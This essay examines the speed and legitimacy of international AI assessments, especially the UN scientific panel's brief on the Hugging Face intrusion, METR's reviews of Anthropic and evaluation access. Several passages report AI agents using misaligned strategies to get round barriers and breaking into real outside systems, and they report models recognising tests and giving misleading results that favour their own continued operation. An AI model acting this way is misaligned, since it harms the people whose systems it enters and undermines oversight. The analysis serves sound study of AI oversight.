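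The most frequently updated source on the incident was OpenAI, the company whose conduct was in question, and it changed its account as it learned more. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with separate updates for July, August and September, OpenAI says it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had used misaligned strategies, ones that conflict with what people wanted, to solve hard tasks. It also says that the model mainly responsible was a research model it used only internally.

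### What the panel's brief added

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, between eight and nine weeks after the news broke and 26 days after METR's investigation. The brief lists the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research as its sources, and adds no new evidence about the incident.

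The panel's contribution was to explain what the evidence meant for governments. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It also distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in this incident, outside a laboratory.

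The panel also pointed out that an agent's failure at one company can do damage at another or in a different country, so anyone who looks only at their own incidents will miss some of the patterns. Neither company was well placed to make this point. The panel therefore looked at how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle incidents, and offered their methods as options without recommending any. This helps a minister in a country with no AI developers, who has little reason to read a technical report from OpenAI but may well have to decide whether to join an international reporting scheme.

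The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and said that stopping this activity did not prove people would keep control of more capable agents. It could not say whether safeguards designed now will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. These gaps are reasonable, since nobody else had good answers either.

The press release is much more strongly worded than the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is hard to reconcile with the brief's decision not to estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. Most people will have learned of the brief through coverage of the release. The European disease agency made the opposite mistake in February 2020, when its "currently low" rating understated the risk.

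The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions at the same web address, with the earlier ones listed below. Keeping a version history is a sensible practice that living reviews also use. In a small sign of hurry, the press release repeats one sentence of a panel member's quotation almost word for word.

### Was nine weeks fast enough?

The panel did well compared with other assessment bodies. It took ten days less to get from METR's investigation to its brief than WHO took to get from trial results to advice on remdesivir, and much less time than IPBES took to produce its workshop report on pandemics. Disease agencies, however, are far quicker than the panel.

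An earlier brief might have been worse. In early August the panel would have had little information beyond what the companies had chosen to say, and OpenAI still regarded the incident mainly as a security matter. If the panel had adopted that view, it would have had to retract it a month later. The panel has no format for a shorter note, but a page or two in the first week setting out what was and wasn't known would have carried little risk and might have steadied the argument over public weights.

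Diplomacy probably influenced the release date as much as the evidence did. World leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the release. If the brief could have been ready a week or two sooner, waiting for that audience was reasonable.

A bigger weakness is that the brief covers a single incident, and others followed. By 23 October, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) listed announcements in which companies described AI that appeared to evade human instructions. A running record of such cases would suit the evidence better than a separate brief for each.

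### Misalignment or bad security?

The sharpest criticism of the brief came two weeks later, in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson's *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They object to the panel's choice of this case, its framing and the remedies it discusses, and they find the panel itself opaque. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, closes off the legitimate routes and enforces its rules weakly. Calling this misalignment, in their view, moves the blame from the company to the model.

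The panel had conceded part of this in its press release, where it said the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be at fault for building a weak barrier whether or not its agents were inclined to look for a way around it.

The two explanations lead to different remedies, though. If the barrier was the only problem, OpenAI can largely resolve it by building a better one. If current training methods produce agents that search for ways around barriers, each new generation will test the barriers harder, and a fix that works in 2026 may fail in 2027. One incident cannot settle which explanation is right. OpenAI's move towards the second is some evidence for it, since the company has seen more of the data than anyone else. But OpenAI also has a reason to prefer that explanation, because misalignment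 is a problem for the whole industry, while ignoring a warning in May was the company's own failing.

Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the brief's language is stronger. The panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and imply no humanlike mind. But they point out that elsewhere in the brief the panel compares the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for their group. Officials reading quickly will take such phrases literally. However, the critics go too far when they treat what agents write as merely plausible text. It can help an investigator predict what agents will do next, which is what matters for a safety assessment.

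As a remedy, they want governments to hold companies liable for damage under existing law. The panel discusses liability but raises difficulties, such as how to prove causation and what to do about losses too large for one firm to cover. Its mandate did not allow it to recommend liability, but it still had to decide how many pages to give each option, and that choice can influence policy even without a recommendation.

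### A brief on a slower subject

The second thematic brief, on capacity-building, was out by 20 November, when the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed it. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Task-specific applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. But systems that work well in English can perform much worse in other languages, and people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

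The panel makes no recommendations here either, but it describes what countries are doing, from national training programmes to shared computing. A particularly practical example is writing test questions with native speakers, which lets a government find out for itself how a model performs in the country's own language, something it cannot learn from a score published elsewhere.

None of this was urgent. The July report had already said that access to AI does not bring equal benefits without skills, data and institutions, and that will probably still be true in 2028. But the subject makes sense for a panel that answers to the whole General Assembly, because most member states will never train a frontier model and would soon lose interest if the panel wrote only about AI agents escaping human control.

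Neither brief covered a subject that the panel had listed in July. The list included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, and left room for new issues. The format is meant to allow this flexibility, though each unplanned brief presumably delays a planned one. The panel also did not use the briefs to revise its July figures on AI capabilities, although several were badly out of date by December and the panel had said the report would be "updated progressively throughout the year".

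### Two bodies with one chair

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Main reports | January 2025, February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary), next due for May 2027 |
| Interval | About a year | Annual |
| Short papers | Two Key Updates, October and November 2025 | Two thematic briefs, September and November 2026 |
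| Publication lag | About two months | Two or three months for benchmark scores in the July report |
| Outside review | Experts, companies, civil society and a panel of government nominees | None mentioned for the July report, consultation to follow |
| Approval | Writers decide | Broad consensus of the 40 members, no UN approval |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Benefits, risks and effects of civilian AI |

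The Safety Report has the stronger review process, while the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the stronger mandate. The panel states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. It is unclear whether governments will trust findings they had no chance to approve.

The two bodies overlap most on frontier AI. They describe the same rise in capabilities and the same weaknesses in testing, and both base their case for action on the evidence dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 Safety Report on that dilemma and on the patchy state of AI governance. Besides Bengio, the two bodies share the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, who sits on the UN panel and is listed among the advisers to the second Key Update.

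Agreement between two independent assessments gives governments stronger evidence than a single report, but these two groups share a leader and one report cites the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The overlap is still useful as insurance, because either could stop while the other continued. The Safety Report depends on summits that any host could drop, and the UN panel depends on donors. Something like this may already have happened in 2026, when the panel's briefs took over the role that Key Updates had played the year before.

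Most of the panel's work does not duplicate anything. The Safety Report team would have had no reason to write about shared computing or farming, and the panel has no room to cover technical safeguards in the same depth. The inefficiency is mainly in the timing. If a third edition of the Safety Report appears in February 2027, governments will get two overviews of frontier AI within about three months, then nothing comparable for nine months. Publishing the two reports six months apart would shorten the longest wait from about nine months to six without anyone having to write faster.

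## Can a panel find out in time what AI systems can do?

A panel that writes faster will still publish old findings if its evidence arrives late. Evidence about a frontier model usually passes through several organisations before an assessor can cite it. A company trains the model and tests it in private. The company may then release the model, which lets outside researchers run their own tests and write the papers that assessors read.

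### From a company's model to a public finding

Cases from 2026 give a rough idea of how long the steps take.

| Step | Case | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company discovers a capability, then announces it | Hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, March to April | About a month |
| Cut-off of a company's risk report, then publication | Anthropic, July to August | 30 days |
| Company publishes, then an outside reviewer responds | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, February to March | 29 days |
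| The same | Two sections of Anthropic's August report | 67 and 83 days |
| Researchers finish writing test questions, then publish results | Humanity's First Exam, July to November | About 4 months |
| Newest scores appear, then an international assessment | UN panel, spring to July | 2 to 3 months |

The Mythos dates come from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an article by campaigners against superhuman AI. METR (2026) published the review that took 29 days and also wrote the two slower ones.

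A panel that wants findings checked by somebody outside the company has to wait for the check. METR's two later reviews came out 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the cut-off for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). If the panel then needs two to three months, as the UN panel did, the findings will be five to seven months old when it publishes. At the current doubling time, METR's time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.7 to 3.6 in that period. They would have roughly doubled even if the panel published as soon as the reviews came out. The panel could instead cite Anthropic's own report in August, which would save two or three months, but nobody outside the company would have checked the findings.

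Part of the wait for a review is avoidable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. Because Anthropic had shared its drafts, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day as the report, 28 October, and readers got the claim and the criticism together. Papers can also be more up to date than the table suggests. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting its questions.

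These delays are counted from when a company knows what its model can do or has done, and finding that out can take longer than everything that follows. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not notice until August and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the case, and that staff came across the missing files while gathering material to share with METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Preparing files for outside review helped uncover the incident before METR had read any of them.

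Some models are never released. Anthropic's August report covers one identified only as "Model 2", and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident in July was also for internal use. Nobody outside the company can test such a model without permission.

### Tests that companies choose

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers. With that many available, a company can usually find some on which its new model does well, and reporting those makes the model look more capable than it is. When a company tests for dangerous abilities, it has the opposite incentive, because a high score may oblige it to delay a release or pay for safeguards. A panel therefore can't correct for selection by assuming that every company result is too high.

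Companies also decide what counts as enough evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. The argument relied substantially on tests and monitoring that outsiders could not see, and on a survey of the company's own staff. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. That is a good result for outside review, but anyone who cited the report in March would have relied on an inadequately supported argument.

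### Tests that stop working

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly, and so close to the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with an index:

S = exp(−R²)

Here R is the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, divided by the standard error of that gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had high saturation (an S of at least 0.7).

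The figure of 29 depends on a choice in the method. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the team calculated the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 91%, S is about 0.78 (high saturation) when the test is treated as having 20 questions, but below 0.01 (the lowest category) when all 400 are counted. When the team used the real numbers of questions on its data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order hardly changed. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Its finding that larger tests hold up better is also partly built into the index, because more questions mean less noise.

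Using newer tests does not reliably avoid saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

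Keeping test questions secret can still prevent a different problem, inflated scores. If questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model can repeat what it has seen. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private for this reason. A saturated test, by contrast, hides further progress. Companies' internal tests can saturate too. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

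### Best performance and reliable performance

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best. Kelly and colleagues instead measured how often models fail at easy questions. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and put each question to every model several times. Each of 12 representative models had at least a 98.5% chance of getting one or more of 16 answers within a group right, but the chance of getting all 16 right ranged from 19% to 92%.

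The floor also helps locate the mistakes. If a model got 97% of single answers right and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The five best models averaged 86%, so their mistakes must cluster in particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. A hospital or ministry can work around a weakness like that if somebody tells it about it.

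The team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. People answering once got 91% of the original questions (one per group) right, below the best models' single-try scores on the whole set.

A panel should state whether it is reporting a model's ceiling, the best it can do over many tries, or its floor, what it can do reliably. To judge whether someone could misuse a model to attack a power grid, a panel needs the ceiling, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. It needs the floor to judge whether a model can run part of a hospital. A panel that gives only the usual single-try score will understate the risk of misuse and overstate the model's reliability.

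### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising test environments and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are also getting harder to oversee.

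Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Investigators then had to work out whether the models would have done the same if they had known the systems were real. A model's record in tests is therefore weaker evidence about its behaviour than about its abilities, because an ability is hard to fake, though a model can hide one.

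### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's autumn 2026 reviews are a good test of what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

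For this review METR saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR saw far more for its next two publications. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published a week after the work ended, quicker than any step in the table.

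METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

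Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable if faster AI development is itself dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served.

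We have a little evidence of what a company's public wording can conceal. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but few readers would have guessed a number so close to the limit. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

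The contrast between October and November suggests that an evaluator who sees more may be able to publish less of it, but the difference is not always so large. In the spring, METR examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing further that mattered to the conclusions. Rivals probably gain more from learning why a competitor's research is speeding up than from learning how it monitors its agents.

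### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might require an accountant to give up an audit, and that it shares a building with some of them.

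METR has twice said publicly that an Anthropic risk report was inadequate, which is some evidence against the harsher version of this criticism. The point about access is harder to answer. During the autumn visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR could not insist on it. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. This is careful practice, but METR lacks a bank supervisor's power to demand documents.

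### Who could supply evidence continuously?

A panel needs regular evidence between such visits. The main possible sources differ in how often they report, what information they can access and who controls them.

| Source | Interval | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI security institutes | Irregular | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Public bodies, but companies largely decide what they see |
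| METR | Often within weeks of a major release, with occasional deeper reviews | Public models, internal data by invitation | Nonprofit, but companies supply access and free use of models |
| Epoch AI | Often within weeks of a major release | Mostly public models | Nonprofit, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath |
| Incident databases | Continuous | Press reports and public disclosures | High, but they miss what nobody has made public |
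| Mandatory incident reports | Days after a company notices an incident | Internal events | The law compels the report, but the company writes it |

The institutes can report findings quickly. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later. The institute had run the tests itself, so it did not have to wait for the company's account. An international network connects it with similar institutes in other countries. If they all ran the same tests on the same day each quarter, a panel could cite the results as a series, and governments without their own institute could use them too.

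These sources are less separate than they look in the table. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. It also built a programming benchmark with Epoch AI (METR, 2026). A panel that found the same conclusion in three places might be reading the work of the same few people.

Incident databases can show a panel what has gone wrong across many companies, but they mostly collect what journalists and companies have already published, so they could not have listed the January break-in before September. Mandatory reports can reveal incidents that companies have not published. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law keeps these reports confidential and provides for anonymised public summaries once a year, so a panel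 would need an agreement with the state to see the reports in time. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. The same August risk report disclosed a gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic had not noticed for eleven months, and no reporting deadline would have revealed it sooner.

### An AI version of the monitoring stations

Of the sources in the table, testers who buy access to a released model are most like the stations that traced CFC-11, because they do not need the maker's cooperation. METR and Epoch AI already test models this way and have results going back years. A panel could therefore set up something like a monitoring network for released models fairly cheaply, by paying several groups in different countries to run the same tests soon after each major release.

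Tests of AI capabilities would need replacing far more often than an air sampler does. When models score near the maximum on a test, the testers should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, as weather services do when they change a thermometer. Otherwise the old and new scores can't be compared and the series breaks, as it did for several of the UN panel's figures within five months.

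Outsiders can measure much less about unreleased models. Researchers can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images and its power supply, which shows roughly how much computing a company has, but not what the computers are doing or whether a new model can find software flaws. To learn that, a panel needs people inside the company or reports from it. Unlike readings from a monitoring station, both depend on what the company notices and agrees to share.

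### What confidential access would cost

A panel could ask for the access that METR had in the autumn. With that access, it would learn about new capabilities months earlier and could warn governments about a model before its release. But readers of an assessment can normally trace a finding back to its evidence, and in this case they would have to trust the panel's judgement.

Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, points out that companies learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents. Openness also brings in scientists who do not profit from faster development and lets them judge an evaluator's work. If evaluators published only their verdicts, companies could hire the friendliest evaluators and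 nobody would know. Cotra concedes that full openness is impossible, and METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation.

No company is likely to show its unreleased work to all 40 members of the UN panel, which includes both Americans and Chinese. If two or three members saw the work and reported back, the other 37 or 38, like METR's readers, would not have seen the evidence and could hardly join a consensus on it.

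The panel would probably do better to leave confidential work to evaluators and set conditions for using their results. An evaluator should list what the company removed, as METR did in November, and say which conclusions depend on it. The panel could then give those conclusions lower confidence than ones anybody can check. Companies could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a year, unless it would help someone build a weapon or attack a system. Competitive secrets in AI lose much of their value in that time, and outside scientists could then check whether the evaluator had been right.

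## Does a faster assessment lose the trust of governments?

Governments usually cannot check an AI panel's evidence themselves, and when the panel works fast they have little time to comment on its drafts. They have to trust it, and the disputes of the past year suggest that their trust depends on more than speed.

### Why speed and inclusion pull apart

Governments are more likely to accept an assessment that their own experts worked on, but every extra participant slows it down, because somebody has to translate drafts, answer comments and settle disagreements. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice of subjects makes it even harder to be both quick and widely accepted. Many countries worry less about the risks of frontier AI than about missing its benefits, so a report needs to cover both to win their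 support. A broader report takes longer to write and gives governments more to disagree about, and countries that care most about the risks may feel that it draws attention away from them.

Asking governments to collect the evidence could also delay an assessment. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* considers a system in which each country assesses its own AI risks and reports to the UN, as countries already do for epidemics. Governments would take more responsibility for the results, but some national reports would arrive late or unfinished, and waiting for them would delay the global assessment.

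### The UN panel's distance from governments

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) argues that the UN panel's authority is at risk because the panel has so little connection to governments and so few settled rules. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI.

The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary in which all member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel has no plenary. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that left the procedures to the panel's co-chairs and up to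 three vice-chairs. The chairs had to work these out while writing the first report, with members who mostly met online and mostly did not know how the UN works.

Distance from governments may also be an advantage, because it lets the panel publish unwelcome findings promptly. Its September brief on the Hugging Face incident concerned an American company, and it suggested that keeping AI safe may take joint action by countries as well as good management inside companies, according to the United Nations press release. The United States objects to a UN role in governing AI and would be unlikely to have approved that suggestion. The brief came out nine weeks after the news. If governments had needed to approve it line by line, it would probably have come out much later or not at all.

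An independent panel can still publish its procedures without giving any government a say in its findings. Britain asked for this in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. In June it asked the co-chairs whether they would publish their methodology, and neither said that day whether they would, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Oweke's point about procedure is therefore convincing even if governments should stay out of the drafting.

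A panel that excludes governments still has to compromise. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told the same meeting that "consensus has a cost". When 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings take the most negotiation. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She told reporters at a United Nations press conference on 1 July that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

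Delegations at the June meeting seemed more worried about delay than about haste. The EU asked what the panel could publish between annual reports and suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, and Indonesia asked how the panel would keep its assessments timely. No delegation complained that the panel was working too fast, though diplomats tend to be polite on such occasions and they had not yet seen the report.

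### The proposal for two processes

The Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University held a workshop in July 2024, before the UN panel existed. After it, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be fast, inclusive and scientifically deep at once, so they proposed two. The UN would run a broad process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and officials would write reports together in cycles of several years. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse this group's questions but would not control its text.

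The narrow report needed a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues found a weakness in each candidate. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but included only a small group of friendly countries, and China was not among them. The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports but was seen as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, had fewer political liabilities but unreliable funding.

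They wanted the two processes to share advisers, and people from each to attend the other's meetings. They also wanted the UN to publicly request the yearly report as a source for its own report. But they warned against linking the publication dates, because a delay in the UN process would then hold up the faster one.

| | Proposed UN process | Proposed narrow report | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
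|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benefits and risks of AI | Risks of advanced AI | Benefits, risks and effects of civilian AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| Interval | Several years | A year or less | A year | About a year |
| Governments' part in the text | Write it with scientists | Endorse the questions | None | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Permanent host | UN | Still to be chosen | UN | None |

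Two bodies now exist, and scientists run both on a roughly yearly schedule. Pouget and colleagues proposed a different division of work that included a slow process with governments deeply involved, but nobody has built that process.

The closest model for the UN panel is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments commission and review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and has less to do with economic competition. Governments have even less say in the AI panel's work, since they do not review its drafts.

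They also predicted that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win political legitimacy. The content doesn't look diluted so far. The panel's first brief was about losing control of AI agents, and one group of critics complains that its July report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence. Political legitimacy is harder to judge after only five months.

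The hoped-for cooperation between the UN panel and the Safety Report has happened informally, through shared members. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of the evidence. Pouget and colleagues had warned the UN not to depend too much on one outside report, because countries that had no part in writing it might reject the result.

Faster assessments leave out the process in which governments help write the text. That process would be too slow for frontier AI, but it could be worth the wait for AI in schools, because education ministries would have to carry out any resulting policies and are more likely to act on a text they helped to write.

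### Voting instead of consensus

Voting is another way to involve governments without giving any one of them a veto. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a council of 40 governments above a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, but a two-thirds vote would be enough.

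If all 40 governments voted, 27 would have to agree to alter a sentence. No single government could block the report, but 14 together could. To reduce the harm from such a deadlock, Morse and colleagues propose that working groups release reports every six months, which would need only the experts' approval.

| Text | Who decides | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Governments, by consensus | Hold up a sentence |
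| Report under the Oxford proposal | 40 governments, by two thirds if necessary | Add a footnote |
| UN panel's report | 40 experts | Have the disagreement stated at the end |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, if government nominees cannot agree | Comment on drafts |

The UN's governments did not adopt the council. Bengio explained in June that each of the panel's experts could read the finished report and decide whether to sign off on it. Anyone who refused could not veto the report, but it would record their disagreement, and in the end nobody refused.

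The Safety Report's rule is the quickest. Its chair and secretariat seek consensus among the government nominees, and the chair makes the final decision if that fails, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The 2024 interim report still printed a short dissent from Ireland's representative, who found its tone "excessively negative".

A two-thirds rule works only if most governments broadly agree. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 58% voted in favour, which would not have met a two-thirds rule. The draft was about the UN's role, and governments may divide less sharply over scientific findings. But the Oxford council would have to approve findings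 about the companies and countries over which governments are competing.

### Could a research conference do it?

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford would leave governments out altogether. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, collecting it and forming a consensus about what it means. It argues that the Safety Report collects evidence well but its team is too busy to form a consensus too, and that the AI summits are too political to do so. The American message at the summits, for example, changed between 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about the full range of AI's risks, and 2025, when Vice President J.D. Vance spoke about "AI opportunity" instead.

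NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani wants it to try small consensus exercises modelled on the IPCC, whose authors argue until they agree or set out their rival views, and never vote.

The conference could give governments a more convincing account of what AI researchers think than a panel of 40 can, but it is less suited to winning governments' trust. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if it reflects expertise and scientists can easily take part, but a minister in Kenya or Bangladesh is more likely to ask whether anybody spoke for their country. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could be adapted to manage this, though they were written for judging papers, where much less is at stake.

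### The disputes over the UN panel

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that she also said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate".

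The co-chairs reply that the panel dictates nothing. Bengio said in July that its work would become "very politicized" if it made recommendations. Their reply addresses the charge of dictating but not the American view that the UN should leave the subject alone. The United States objected before the panel had held a meeting, so it cannot have been reacting to hurried work. It has also left the IPCC, which is as slow and as closely tied to governments as any assessment body, so a slower AI panel would probably not have gained its support.

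Ukraine supported the panel but complained that the expert Russia had nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The general reply to such concerns is that members serve in a personal capacity, but this is a promise about their behavior that outsiders cannot easily check.

The same difficulty arises with companies. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to Oweke. When the EU asked in June how the panel handles such conflicts, Ressa listed continuing disclosures of interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the July report contained no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts'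 declarations in a searchable database.

Four employees among 40 members seem unlikely to control the findings, and they may know things that the other members don't, as the engineers on the ozone treaty's technology panel do. I think the panel should publish the declarations. Doing so would take too little time to delay a report.

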